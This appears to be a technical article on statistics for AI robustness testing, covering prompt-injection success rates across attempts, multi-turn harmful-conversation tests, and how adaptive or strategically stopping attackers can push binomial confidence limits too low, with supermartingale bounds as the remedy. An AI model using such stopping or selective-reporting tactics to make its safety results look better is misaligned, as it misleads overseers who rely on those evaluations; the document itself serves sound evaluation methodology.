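In its system cards, which describe its tests of new models, Anthropic reports how often prompt injection succeeds within different numbers of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the security firm Gray Swan supplied that test. The Decoder's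 *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that went up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
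| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate using the formula for independent attempts. Every measured figure is lower, as expected if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The tool-selecting agent shows the same pattern. It failed about half of its one-round trials, so it would have withstood ten independent rounds in about 1 of 1,000 trials, but it withstood an attacker with feedback in 180 of 1,000.

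Opus 5's observed accuracy was 98.0%, counting each scenario with up to 15 attempts as one trial. As an illustration, if the benchmark had 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios and the attacker succeeded in 20, the 95% upper limit on accuracy would be 98.7%. This would also be an upper limit on worst-case accuracy for any class that includes these attacks, even if attackers had more than 15 attempts, because they could stop early. The 95% lower limit of 97.1% would apply only to these attacks on scenarios of this kind.

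The same card reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample and each was one trial, the failure rate against that attacker is at most 2.3%, with 95% confidence. The result gives no upper bound on worst-case accuracy below the trivial 100%.

According to a comparison in VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score. A reader can't convert one format into the other without knowing how much the scenarios differ.

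### Whole conversations as trials

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to conversations. The researchers took 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime. For each goal they collected 100 related but milder questions, and linked pairs that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates. Each trial is a conversation made up of several of these questions. In some variants the conversation follows a random path along the links, and in another the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one. A judge model decides whether the conversation produced a catastrophic answer. The researchers ran 50 conversations for each goal and variant, and calculated two-sided 95% exact binomial intervals.

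Their main results are lower limits on the probability of a catastrophic answer. These are equivalent to upper limits on accuracy, so they also hold for stronger attackers. The highest lower limit was for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with a median of 72% over the goals, in a variant that sometimes adds text meant to break the model's safety training.

Fifty conversations are enough to show that a weak model is dangerous, but far too few to show that a strong one is safe. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological weapons, the median interval ran from 0.1% to 10.6%, the interval for one catastrophic conversation in 50. With no catastrophic conversations, the upper limit would still have been 7.1%. Six models, 68 goals and four variants also make 1,632 intervals, and up to about 41 of the lower limits could be too high by chance alone. This should have little effect on the medians, but it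 could mislead a reader who picked out the single most alarming goal.

Testing a larger space of conversations made more difference compared with single questions than with fixed five-question scripts. For Claude Sonnet 4, the lower limit was more than five percentage points above the single-question rate in 95 of the 160 combinations of goal and variant in cybercrime. It exceeded the rate for the fixed scripts by that much in only 16.

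An evaluator could instead bound each turn of a conversation separately and multiply. If every turn is safe with probability at least $p$, whatever came before, then $k$ turns are all safe with probability at least $p^k$. This bound shrinks exponentially with the length of the conversation. At 99% per turn, it guarantees 90% over ten turns but only 37% over a hundred. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on it by grouping similar conversation states and accounting for how the model's margin of safety changes from turn to turn. Both approaches need a value of $p$ that holds in every state the conversation can reach, and sampling can't establish one for states that never came up. Counting whole conversations avoids this requirement, but the result holds only for conversations generated the same way.

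## How the binomial bound fails when the attacker learns

A ten-round attack can count as one trial because the attacker forgets everything before the next attack begins. If the attacker instead keeps its memory across 1,000 attacks, the conditional failure rate $r_t$ of each trial depends on how the earlier trials went. The evaluator, having fixed the number of trials in advance, counts the failures as before and calculates the exact binomial limit. The result is still a valid 95% limit, but usually on a different rate from the one the evaluator had in mind.

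### What survives with a fixed number of trials

Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next trial fails with probability at least $m$. In the earlier thought experiment with random numbers, a trial now fails if its number is below $r_t$. Let the computer also keep a second tally, in which a trial counts as a failure only if the number is below $m$. Since $m$ is never above $r_t$, every failure in the second tally is also a real one. The second tally takes no notice of the attacker, so it is the count $Y$ from $n$ independent trials with failure rate $m$. The real count $X$ can't be smaller than $Y$, and therefore

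$$P(X \le k) \le P(Y \le k) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Statisticians describe this by saying that $X$ is *stochastically at least* binomial with parameters $n$ and $m$. The upper limit $U$ rises with the count, so $U(X)$ is at least $U(Y)$, and

$$P\big(U(X) < m\big) \le P\big(U(Y) < m\big) \le \alpha.$$

*Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the general lemma for replacing dependent trials with independent ones when every conditional probability is bounded. *Probability Trees* (2025) derives a binomial bound for dependent trials by representing each possible history as a branch of a tree.

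The same argument works in the other direction. If no conditional failure rate can exceed $M$, then $X$ is stochastically at most binomial with parameters $n$ and $M$, and the exact lower limit on the failure rate is at or below $M$ with 95% confidence. As long as the attacks stay in the class and the system doesn't change, $M$ can be $1 - a_{\min}$. The upper limit of 99.92% on worst-case accuracy, calculated earlier for 3 failures in 1,000 i.i.d. trials, therefore remains correct when the attacker learns from trial to trial.

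The upper limit on the failure rate, which evaluators usually want to publish, has a much weaker guarantee. It is guaranteed only for $m$, the lowest rate the attacker's strategy could produce. If the rate starts at 0.1% and rises to 2.1% once the attacker thinks of courier messages, the limit of 0.77% is guaranteed only for the 0.1% rate. If the attacker sometimes sends harmless messages, $m$ is zero and the guarantee is trivial, because any upper limit is at least zero.

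### Unequal rates without learning

The average rate $\bar p$ lies between $m$ and $M$, and whether the upper limit covers it depends on why the rates differ. Suppose the attacker decides before the test to send 900 routine requests with a failure rate of 0.1%, then 100 courier messages with a failure rate of 2.1%, regardless of the results. The trials are still independent despite their unequal rates, and $\bar p$ is fixed at 0.3%.

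Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, showed that, among independent trials with a given average rate, the count varies most when all the rates are equal. The variance shows this most simply:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} (p_t - \bar p)^2 .$$

The first term is the binomial variance, and any difference between the rates reduces it. If half the trials are certain to fail and half are certain not to, the count doesn't vary.

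Variance alone doesn't settle what happens to a confidence limit, which depends on the tails of the distribution. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, state Hoeffding's result for the tails. If $B$ is a binomial count with the same number of trials and the same average rate, then

$$P(X \le k) \le P(B \le k) \quad \text{for } k \le n\bar p - 1,$$
$$P(X \le k) \ge P(B \le k) \quad \text{for } k \ge n\bar p .$$

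An upper limit is false when the count is unusually low, and by the first inequality, unusually low counts are rarer than they would be with equal rates. For the timetable above, the limit is false only if there are no failures, because the limit is then 0.299% and the average is 0.300%. This happens in 4.87% of evaluations, compared with 4.96% if the rates were equal. Gleser (1975), in a paper with the same title as Hoeffding's, refined the comparison by showing that moving the rates closer together by averaging them never lowers the probability of a count at least two below the expected number.

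Neither inequality applies when $k$ lies strictly between $n\bar p - 1$ and $n\bar p$, and this gap has caused mistakes. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, list several papers that wrongly claimed the one-sided exact limits always cover the average, and trace the error to an unclear remark in Hoeffding's paper. At 95% confidence, the upper limit needs correcting only when all but one of the trials fail (999 of 1,000, for example), and the lower limit only when exactly one fails. In the worst case, only one of the 1,000 trials can fail, and even then coverage drops only from 95% to 94.87%. The two-sided exact interval needs no correction at any confidence level of 50% or more. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give a formula for the corrected one-sided limits and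 prove that no valid limit that rises with the count can be tighter.

An evaluator can mix easy and hard attacks in any proportion and still use the exact upper limit for the average, as long as the mix is fixed beforehand and the trials are independent. The attacker who switched to courier messages because one had worked at trial 412 meets neither condition.

### Ten failures at the end

Suppose the attacker has no success in the first 990 trials, then finds an attack that always works and uses it in the last 10. The evaluator records 10 failures in 1,000 trials and calculates an upper limit of 1.7% on the failure rate, even though the next attack is certain to succeed.

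The arithmetic is correct. If the early attacks had no chance of succeeding, the average conditional failure rate over the 1,000 trials is 1.0% and the lowest is zero, and the limit covers both. But someone deciding whether to release the chatbot wants to know how often this attacker succeeds now, and 1.7% is too low by a factor of about 59.

Even the average depends heavily on when the test ended. If the evaluator had planned 2,000 trials, the attacker would have kept using its discovery, and the count would have been 1,010 failures. With the same chatbot and attacker, the observed failure rate would have been 50.5% and the upper limit about 52%.

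The binomial formula uses the number of failures but ignores their order. If the trials had been i.i.d., every placement of the ten failures among the 1,000 trials would have been equally likely, and the chance that all ten came at the end would be about 1 in $2.6 \times 10^{23}$. If an evaluator published the order along with the count, readers could notice a pattern this obvious.

However, checking the order of the failures won't catch an attacker that hides its knowledge. Suppose it knew the infallible attack before the test and used it in a random 1% of trials, with hopeless requests in the rest. The trials are then i.i.d., so the failures are scattered at random. The exact limit is valid for that mixture of attacks, but the attacker can still break the chatbot whenever it likes.

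A better response to the run of ten is to freeze the attacker's final method and test it in ten fresh trials. If all ten end in failure, the exact lower limit on the failure rate under that method is 74%, so worst-case accuracy is at most 26%. The original ten failures can't be used in this calculation because the evaluator would be choosing where to start counting after seeing the results. Picking the most successful of several methods raises a similar problem, which needs its own correction.

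### An attacker who stops at the right moment

The 1.7% limit did hold for the average, but an attacker with a different goal can make it fail even for the average, and more often than the permitted 5% of the time.

It is easier here to work with the running total of the conditional failure rates,

$$\Lambda_t = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_t .$$

The published limit is below the average if $\Lambda_n > n\,U(X)$ at the end of the test. So after every trial the attacker compares its running total with $n\,U(k)$, where $k$ is the number of failures so far, and stops attacking as soon as the total is higher. It fills the remaining trials with harmless messages that the chatbot always answers correctly. The total and the count then stay fixed, so the evaluator publishes a limit that is too low.

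To find out how often the attacker manages this, suppose that each separate rate is small. The chance of no failure while the total grows by an amount $x$ is then about $e^{-x}$, no matter how the attacker spreads that amount over the trials. The failures behave like a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events, with the running total in place of time. The thresholds $\lambda_k = n\,U(k)$ are the solutions of

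$$e^{-\lambda_k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\lambda_k^i}{i!} = 0.05,$$

which gives $\lambda_0 = 3.00$, $\lambda_1 = 4.74$ and $\lambda_2 = 6.30$.

The total reaches 3.00 without a failure with probability

$$e^{-\lambda_0} = 5.0\%.$$

This already uses up all the error that a 95% limit allows. If a failure comes sooner, the attacker carries on towards 4.74. It stops there if there has been exactly one failure, which must have come before the total reached 3.00, since otherwise the attacker would already have stopped. The probability is

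$$\lambda_0\, e^{-\lambda_1} = 3.00 \times 0.0087 = 2.6\%.$$

If a second failure comes before 4.74, the attacker goes on towards 6.30 and stops there if no third failure has occurred. Either both failures came before 3.00, or one came before 3.00 and the other between 3.00 and 4.74. Adding the two possibilities gives

$$e^{-\lambda_2}\left[\frac{\lambda_0^2}{2} + \lambda_0(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\right] = 0.00184 \times 9.7 = 1.8\%.$$

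| Failures so far | Running total at which the attacker stops | Probability of stopping there | Total probability of a false limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1.8% | 9.4% |

If the attacker could also use the limit for 3 failures, the total would be 10.8%.

The Poisson approximation changes these figures only slightly. Tang and Tang's bound on its error for independent trials never exceeds the largest single failure rate. As a check, suppose the attacker has one method, which makes the chatbot fail 1% of the time. The attacker gives up after 300 trials if there has been no failure, after 474 if there has been exactly one, and after 629 in any case. An exact calculation for the 1,000-trial test gives probabilities of 4.9%, 2.6% and 1.8% for the false limits with 0, 1 and 2 failures, or 9.3% in total.

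An attacker that worked for the developer and wanted a flattering result might behave like this on purpose. To calculate the best stopping points, it would need to know its own failure rates, which it can't observe directly. But it can follow the rule without knowing them. A contractor who gets bored after 300 fruitless attempts and sends arbitrary messages for the rest of the day is already carrying out the rule's first step.

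An attacker who never stops trying, but improves after each success, can also push the error above 5%. Suppose the attacker starts with a failure rate just above 0.3%, which brings the total to 3.00 by the end of the test if nothing works. After one success, it improves just enough to bring the final total slightly above 4.74, and after a second, slightly above 6.30. If the first success comes at trial 500, the rate must roughly double to about 0.65% from then on. The probabilities are nearly the same as in the table, except that a success in the last few trials would require an implausibly large improvement.

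All these false limits, however, are only slightly too low. In the exact example, the attacker who stops after 300 trials without a failure leaves an average of 0.300% against a published limit of 0.299%. For the average to reach one and a half times the limit, the trials' failure probabilities would have to add up to about 4.5 without a failure occurring, which has only a 1.1% chance. The ten failures at the end left a much larger gap between the limit and the rate at which the next attack succeeds. An evaluator should therefore worry first about publishing a limit on the average when the reader wants to know about the best attack found, and only then about whether the confidence level should be 91% instead of 95%.

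### Repeated looks at the data

The 7.6% in the table matches the figure for the evaluator who extended the test from 1,000 to 1,580 trials after seeing one failure, because the two calculations are the same. At a constant failure rate of 0.3%, the running total is 3.00 after 1,000 trials and 4.74 after 1,580. In both cases, someone looks at the results as they accumulate and stops when they happen to be favourable.

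Fixing the number of trials in advance prevents the evaluator from stopping early, but the attacker can stop making real attempts after trial 300 of 1,000, and the evaluator would count the remaining 700 trials anyway. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to fix the attacks in advance too, and then the attacker could no longer adapt.

Medical statisticians have studied this problem since the middle of the last century, because a researcher running a clinical trial may be tempted to reanalyse the results after every new patient. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how often a researcher who does this at the 5% level finds a "significant" result when there is no effect. In their binomial case, each observation is like a fair coin toss, and the researcher tests after every toss whether the coin is fair. Ludbrook, in *Interim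 analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints some of their results, along with those for normally distributed measurements.

| Observations, with a test after each | True error rate, coin tosses | True error rate, normal measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

Ten coin tosses raise the error rate only slightly because no result can be significant before the sixth toss, as even five heads in a row has a two-sided probability of 6.25%. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the coin calculation by simulation, with 10,000 runs per setting, and also found an error rate of about 22.7% for up to 100 tosses and 26% for up to 150.

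The attacker's 9.4% is lower than most of these figures because it has only three chances to stop. The limit moves only when the chatbot fails, so each number of failures offers one chance, however often the attacker compares its total with the limit. A less robust system, which fails dozens of times in a test, offers many more. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who checks a p-value continuously, and can go on forever, will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one. The error probability also climbs to one, though slowly, for an attacker who can keep adding to its running total without limit.

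In a clinical trial, a statistician can compensate for repeated looks at the data by making each test stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20% in one scenario, and that testing at 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. He also stressed that researchers should specify the number and timing of the looks in the trial's protocol. An evaluator can specify its own looks but can't control the attacker's, so it needs a method that allows for the attacker making a decision after every attempt, such as the bounds based on supermartingales.

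### Similar prompts

The binomial bound can also fail when nobody is learning. The earlier test used 100 random attacks in ten paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of an attack succeed or fail together. If 0.3% of the attacks in the library work against the chatbot, the chance that none of the 100 does is $0.997^{100}$, or 74%. In that case the evaluator sees no failures in 1,000 trials and publishes a limit of 0.299%, which is below the true rate. This nominal 95% limit is therefore false 74% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the most aggressive use of the stopping rule above, with three limits.

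The limit in this case holds for the average conditional failure rate but not for the failure rate over the whole library. In a test without failures, the first paraphrase of each attack has a conditional failure rate of 0.3%, and the other nine have a rate of zero because the first result already establishes that the attack doesn't work. The average is therefore 0.03%, a tenth of the published limit. A method designed for learning attackers, which guarantees a limit on the average conditional failure rate, would therefore not fix the claim about the library.

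Clustered prompts can be handled more simply, by changing the design of the test. The evaluator can count each group of ten paraphrases as one trial, which fails if any of the ten succeeds. The groups are independent if the 100 attacks are independent draws. The failure rate per group is at least the failure rate per prompt, so an upper limit on the group rate is also an upper limit on the prompt rate. An evaluator who can run 1,000 trials does better to draw 1,000 separate attacks and use one wording of each, because the limit after no failures is then about a tenth as high. Putting the paraphrases in random order doesn't help, because the count is the same in any order.

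When the attacker learns, grouping helps only if the attacker forgets everything between groups, which makes the test the same as the one with complete resets. Otherwise, what it learns from one group affects the next, however the evaluator divides the groups. In practice an attacker may cause both problems at once, since the obvious next step after a prompt works is to try variations of it.

A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the number of failures, and sometimes can't from their order either. Ten failures in a row at the end of a test may mean that the attacker has found an attack that always works, or that the last of 100 attacks drawn at random happened to work in all ten of its wordings. In the first case, the next trial will certainly fail. In the second, the next trial is a new draw from the library, and with one working attack in 100 draws, the upper limit on its failure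 rate is 4.7%. To know which case applies, a reader needs the evaluator's record of where each prompt came from and what the attacker had seen when writing it.

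## Bounds that hold when each round depends on the past

The attacker who stopped at the right moment beat the exact binomial limit by comparing its running total with the limit after every trial. A limit that holds simultaneously after every trial would prevent this. Statisticians derive such limits from the mathematics of gambling.

### A fair bet and Ville's inequality

Suppose a critic claims that the chatbot fails 1% of the time, whatever has happened in earlier trials. A gambler who thinks it fails less often starts with one dollar and bets on every trial, at odds that are fair if the critic is right. A dollar on failure pays 100 dollars if the trial fails, and a dollar on success pays about 1.01 dollars if it doesn't. The gambler puts 0.3% of the money on failure and 99.7% on success. A failure then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.003/0.01, or 0.3, and a success multiplies it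 by 0.997/0.99, or about 1.007. If the critic is right, the expected multiplier is

$$0.01 \times \frac{0.003}{0.01} + 0.99 \times \frac{0.997}{0.99} = 1.$$

Voráček describes the same game for coin tosses and points out that, if the critic is right, the gambler's expected wealth stays the same however the gambler divides the money. If the gambler grows rich, either the gambler was lucky or the critic is wrong.

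Write $W_t$ for the wealth after $t$ trials. A process is a *supermartingale* if its expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value:

$$E[W_t \mid \text{trials } 1,\dots,t-1] \le W_{t-1}.$$

If the two sides are always equal, it is a *martingale*. The condition concerns only the next step, so it can hold even when an attacker makes the best possible use of the past.

*Ville's inequality* limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich. If $W_t$ is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative, then

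$$P\left(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha .$$

To prove it for $\alpha = 5\%$, suppose the gambler quits on first reaching 20 dollars or after trial $n$, whichever comes first. Quitting doesn't turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the expected final wealth is at most 1 dollar. If the gambler reaches 20 dollars by trial $n$ with probability $\pi$, those cases contribute at least $20\pi$ to the expectation, and the other cases can't reduce it because wealth is never negative. Hence $20\pi \le 1$, and $\pi$ is at most 5%. This holds for every $n$, so it also holds for a game that never ends.

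Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939. According to *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018), later writers commonly credited it to Joseph Doob, although Doob repeatedly acknowledged that Ville had it first.

An *e-process* is a more general measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It is a nonnegative quantity $E_t$, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every probability distribution the hypothesis allows. A stopping time is any rule for stopping based only on the results so far. Zhou and colleagues give this definition for their audits of AI systems, and *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) cites Ramdas and colleagues (2023) for it. The gambler's wealth is an e-process, and so is any nonnegative quantity that never exceeds such a wealth. An evaluator who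 rejects a hypothesis when $E_t$ reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is true, no matter who decides when to stop.

A *confidence sequence* turns this kind of evidence into limits. It is a series of limits $U_1, U_2, \dots$ on quantities $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ such that

$$P\left(\theta_t \le U_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1\right) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence differs from an ordinary confidence interval because the words "for all $t$" are inside the probability statement. The 95% guarantee therefore covers every $t$ at once, whereas an ordinary 95% limit is guaranteed only for each $t$ separately. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this definition is equivalent to having a correct limit at any random time, including one chosen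 with hindsight. Even if a developer read the complete log and quoted the limit from its most flattering moment, that limit would be false at most 5% of the time.

### Betting against a minimum failure rate

The critic's claim was that every trial fails with probability exactly 1%. The gambler can also bet against the broader hypothesis that every conditional failure rate is *at least* $q$. Before each trial the gambler chooses a number $p_t$ no higher than $q$, using only the past, and wealth changes by the factor

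$$\frac{p_t}{q} \text{ after a failure,} \qquad \frac{1-p_t}{1-q} \text{ after a success.}$$

If the conditional failure rate is $r_t$, the expected factor is

$$r_t\,\frac{p_t}{q} + (1-r_t)\,\frac{1-p_t}{1-q}.$$

This equals 1 when $r_t = q$. It can only fall as $r_t$ rises, because the gambler does at least as well after a success as after a failure. Under the hypothesis, the wealth is therefore a supermartingale for every attacker, so Ville's inequality applies.

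Each factor is also a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observed result at failure rate $p_t$ divided by its probability at rate $q$. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945 multiplies such ratios and stops when the product is large or small enough.

With $q = 1\%$ and $p_t$ fixed at 0.3%, 3 failures in 1,000 trials leave the gambler with

$$0.3^3 \times \left(\frac{0.997}{0.99}\right)^{997} \approx 30 \text{ dollars},$$

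which is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. The evaluator could have stopped as soon as the wealth reached 20.

The gambler's wealth grows fastest, on a logarithmic scale, if $p_t$ equals the true conditional failure rate. At a constant true rate of 0.1%, a gambler who knew the rate and bet against $q = 0.5\%$ would need about 1,250 trials to reach 20 dollars at the expected rate of growth. In practice the gambler has to estimate the rate. Voráček explains that using the observed failure rate leads to bankruptcy, because a gambler who has seen no failures puts nothing on failure and loses everything when one happens. Voráček instead adds half a failure and half a success to the count, which gives the estimate $(F+0.5)/(t+1)$ after $F$ failures in $t$ trials. Against the one-sided hypothesis the gambler must also cap this estimate at $q$, because betting on a rate above $q$ would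 be profitable when the hypothesis is true.

Rejecting the hypothesis shows only that at least one trial had a conditional failure rate below $q$. This is the same weak guarantee that the exact binomial limit gave for the lowest rate $m$. Suppose the attacker's first 598 requests have no chance of making the chatbot fail, and the gambler bets everything on success against $q = 0.5\%$. The gambler's wealth reaches 20 dollars at trial 598, and the gambler stops betting. The attacker then discovers the courier messages and makes the chatbot fail at a rate of 2.1% in the remaining 402 trials. The rejection is correct because the first 598 trials had conditional failure rates below 0.5%, but the average over all 1,000 trials is 0.84%.

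The opposite bet, against the hypothesis that every rate is *at most* $q$, is more useful to an attacker. Large wealth then shows that some attack had a rate above $q$. Zhou and colleagues use this bet to look for failure modes.

Khosravi and Huo distinguish the same two targets on leaderboards, where users vote for the better of two models. They use a betting wealth like this one to show that one model was favoured in at least one comparison, and a process whose logarithm changes in proportion to each result to show that it was favoured on average so far. The average conditional failure rate requires a process of the second kind.

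### Bounding the average

The number of failures in the first $t$ trials is $F_t$, and the running total $r_1 + \cdots + r_t$, written earlier as $\Lambda_t$, is $R_t$. The aim is an upper limit on the unobserved $R_t$ in terms of the observed $F_t$.

Let $X_t$ be 1 if trial $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, and choose a positive number $\lambda$ before the test. Given the past, $e^{-\lambda X_t}$ equals $e^{-\lambda}$ with probability $r_t$ and 1 otherwise, so

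$$E\left[e^{-\lambda X_t} \mid \text{past}\right] = 1 - (1-e^{-\lambda})\,r_t \le \exp\left(-(1-e^{-\lambda})\,r_t\right).$$

The last step uses the fact that $1-x$ is never more than $e^{-x}$. Multiplying $e^{-\lambda X_t}$ by $\exp((1-e^{-\lambda})r_t)$ therefore gives a factor with an expected value of at most 1, and the product of these factors,

$$M_t = \exp\left(-\lambda F_t + (1-e^{-\lambda})\,R_t\right),$$

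is a supermartingale that starts at 1. It grows when the attacker accumulates probability of failure without the failures to match. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and for all $t$ at once,

$$R_t \le \frac{\lambda F_t + \ln(1/\alpha)}{1-e^{-\lambda}} .$$

For the chatbot, take $n = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$. The denominator is 0.632 and $\ln 20$ is 2.996. With no failures, $R_n$ is at most 4.74, so the average conditional failure rate is at most 0.47%. With 3 failures, $R_n$ is at most 9.49 and the average at most 0.95%. The corresponding exact binomial limits, which assume i.i.d. trials, are 0.30% and 0.77%.

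The derivation doesn't require independent trials, a constant failure rate or a fixed number of trials. The developer could update the chatbot during the test, since that only changes later values of $r_t$. In their paper on confidence sequences, Howard and colleagues also estimate the average conditional expectation and note that this requires neither independence nor a common mean. The "past" may include anything the attacker knew before the trial, including the exact wording of the attack it was about to send. The limit then applies to the average failure probability of those exact messages. As with the binomial bound, the scorer must record every failure.

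The same limit holds if the scorer gives partial marks between 0 and 1, for example 0.4 for revealing a street but no house number. $F_t$ is then the sum of the marks. For such a score $x$, the curve $e^{-\lambda x}$ lies on or below the line $1-(1-e^{-\lambda})x$, so the first step of the derivation becomes an inequality in the direction the bound needs. Khosravi and Huo credit Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2024) with building betting confidence sequences for the means of such bounded quantities.

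The process also shows why the definition of an e-process is broader than that of a supermartingale. Take the hypothesis that the average conditional failure rate is at least $c$ after every trial. Replacing the unknown $R_t$ by $ct$ gives

$$E_t = \exp\left(-\lambda F_t + (1-e^{-\lambda})\,ct\right),$$

which the evaluator can calculate, and which is never above $M_t$ if the hypothesis is true. It is therefore an e-process. But if the first trial had a failure rate of $2c$, the hypothesis allows the second to have a rate of zero, and then $E_t$ is certain to rise at the second trial. A supermartingale can't do that.

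An evaluator has to recalculate the limit on the average conditional failure rate as the test goes on, because that average can change. If the attacker has no success in 1,000 trials and then ten in the next hundred, the evaluator must raise the limit from 0.47% to 1.87%. The earlier limit still applies, but only to the average over the first 1,000 trials. For i.i.d. trials, Voráček's confidence sequences can keep the tightest interval so far because the failure rate is fixed.

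### The stopping attacker again

An attacker that chooses when to stop can now succeed with probability at most 5%, the permitted error rate. With $\lambda = 1$, it has to bring its running total to 4.74 with no failures, 6.32 with one failure or 7.90 with two. Under the Poisson approximation, it stops at these points with probabilities of 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.7%, or 2.4% in total, compared with 9.4% under the exact binomial limits.

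If the attacker can go on forever and each failure rate is tiny, the probabilities for all possible counts add up to exactly 5%. Howard and colleagues show in the paper on Chernoff bounds that Ville's inequality is loose only when the process jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Here $M_t$ rises in tiny steps between failures and falls at each failure, so it can't jump past 20 by much. Lowering the limits for some counts would therefore require raising them for others.

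The evaluator who wants to claim a failure rate below 0.3% can now check the results as often as it likes. It can make the claim after 1,580 trials with no failures, 2,108 with one or 2,635 with two, and the chance that it ever makes a false claim is at most 5%. The exact binomial limit would allow the claim after 998 trials with no failures, but the evaluator would have to fix the number of trials in advance.

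### The Azuma–Hoeffding bound

A better-known inequality for dependent trials gives a much higher limit. Hoeffding, whose comparison of unequal failure rates dates from 1956, published a bound on sums of independent bounded quantities in 1963 and remarked that it extends to martingales. Kazuoki Azuma developed the extension in 1967. For a test with a fixed number of trials, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

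$$P(R_n - F_n \ge x) \le \exp(-2x^2/n).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $x = \sqrt{n \ln(20)/2}$, which is 38.7 for 1,000 trials. With no failures, the limit on the average conditional failure rate is 3.9%, about eight times the 0.47% from the exponential process.

Some textbooks state the inequality with $\exp(-x^2/2n)$ on the right, which would double the limit to 7.7%. That version assumes only that each difference $r_t - X_t$ lies between $-1$ and 1, an interval of length 2. But once the past has determined $r_t$, the difference can only be $r_t$ or $r_t - 1$, which are 1 apart, so the sharper version applies.

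Even the sharper version is far too cautious for a robust system, because it allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have, 1/4, in every trial. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the variance is about 0.003, or 84 times smaller, which makes random variation about nine times smaller than the inequality allows for. When an attacker's running total reaches 38.7, the chance that no failure has occurred is only about $e^{-38.7}$, or 2 in $10^{17}$, but the inequality only bounds it at 5%.

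The exponential process avoids the problem by measuring variation with the failure rates themselves. It can be rewritten as

$$M_t = \exp\left(\lambda(R_t - F_t) - (e^{-\lambda} - 1 + \lambda)\,R_t\right).$$

The first term measures how far the failures have fallen below their expected number. The second accounts for the variation that chance alone would produce, and it is small when the failure rates are small. Azuma–Hoeffding replaces the second term with $\lambda^2 t/8$, which is the same at every failure rate. According to Howard and colleagues in the Chernoff paper, bounds of the Poisson type improve substantially on Hoeffding's when the probability is close to 0 or 1. David Freedman extended such a bound to martingales in 1975.

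The ranking reverses for systems that fail often. With 500 failures in 1,000 trials, Azuma–Hoeffding gives a limit of 53.9%, while the exponential process gives 55.7% even with the best possible $\lambda$. Hoeffding's term is also a reasonable choice for Khosravi and Huo's leaderboard process, because two closely matched models each win about half their comparisons.

### Choosing λ

The evaluator must fix $\lambda$ before the test, and a good choice depends on the number of failures to come. A large $\lambda$ gives a low limit if there are no failures but charges heavily for each one. A small $\lambda$ charges less per failure but starts from a higher limit. For a given count $F$, the lowest limit comes from the $\lambda$ that satisfies

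$$e^{\lambda} - 1 - \lambda = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{F}.$$

For 3 failures this is about 1.15, which gives a limit of 0.94%, compared with 0.95% for $\lambda = 1$, so a rough guess at $\lambda$ is good enough.

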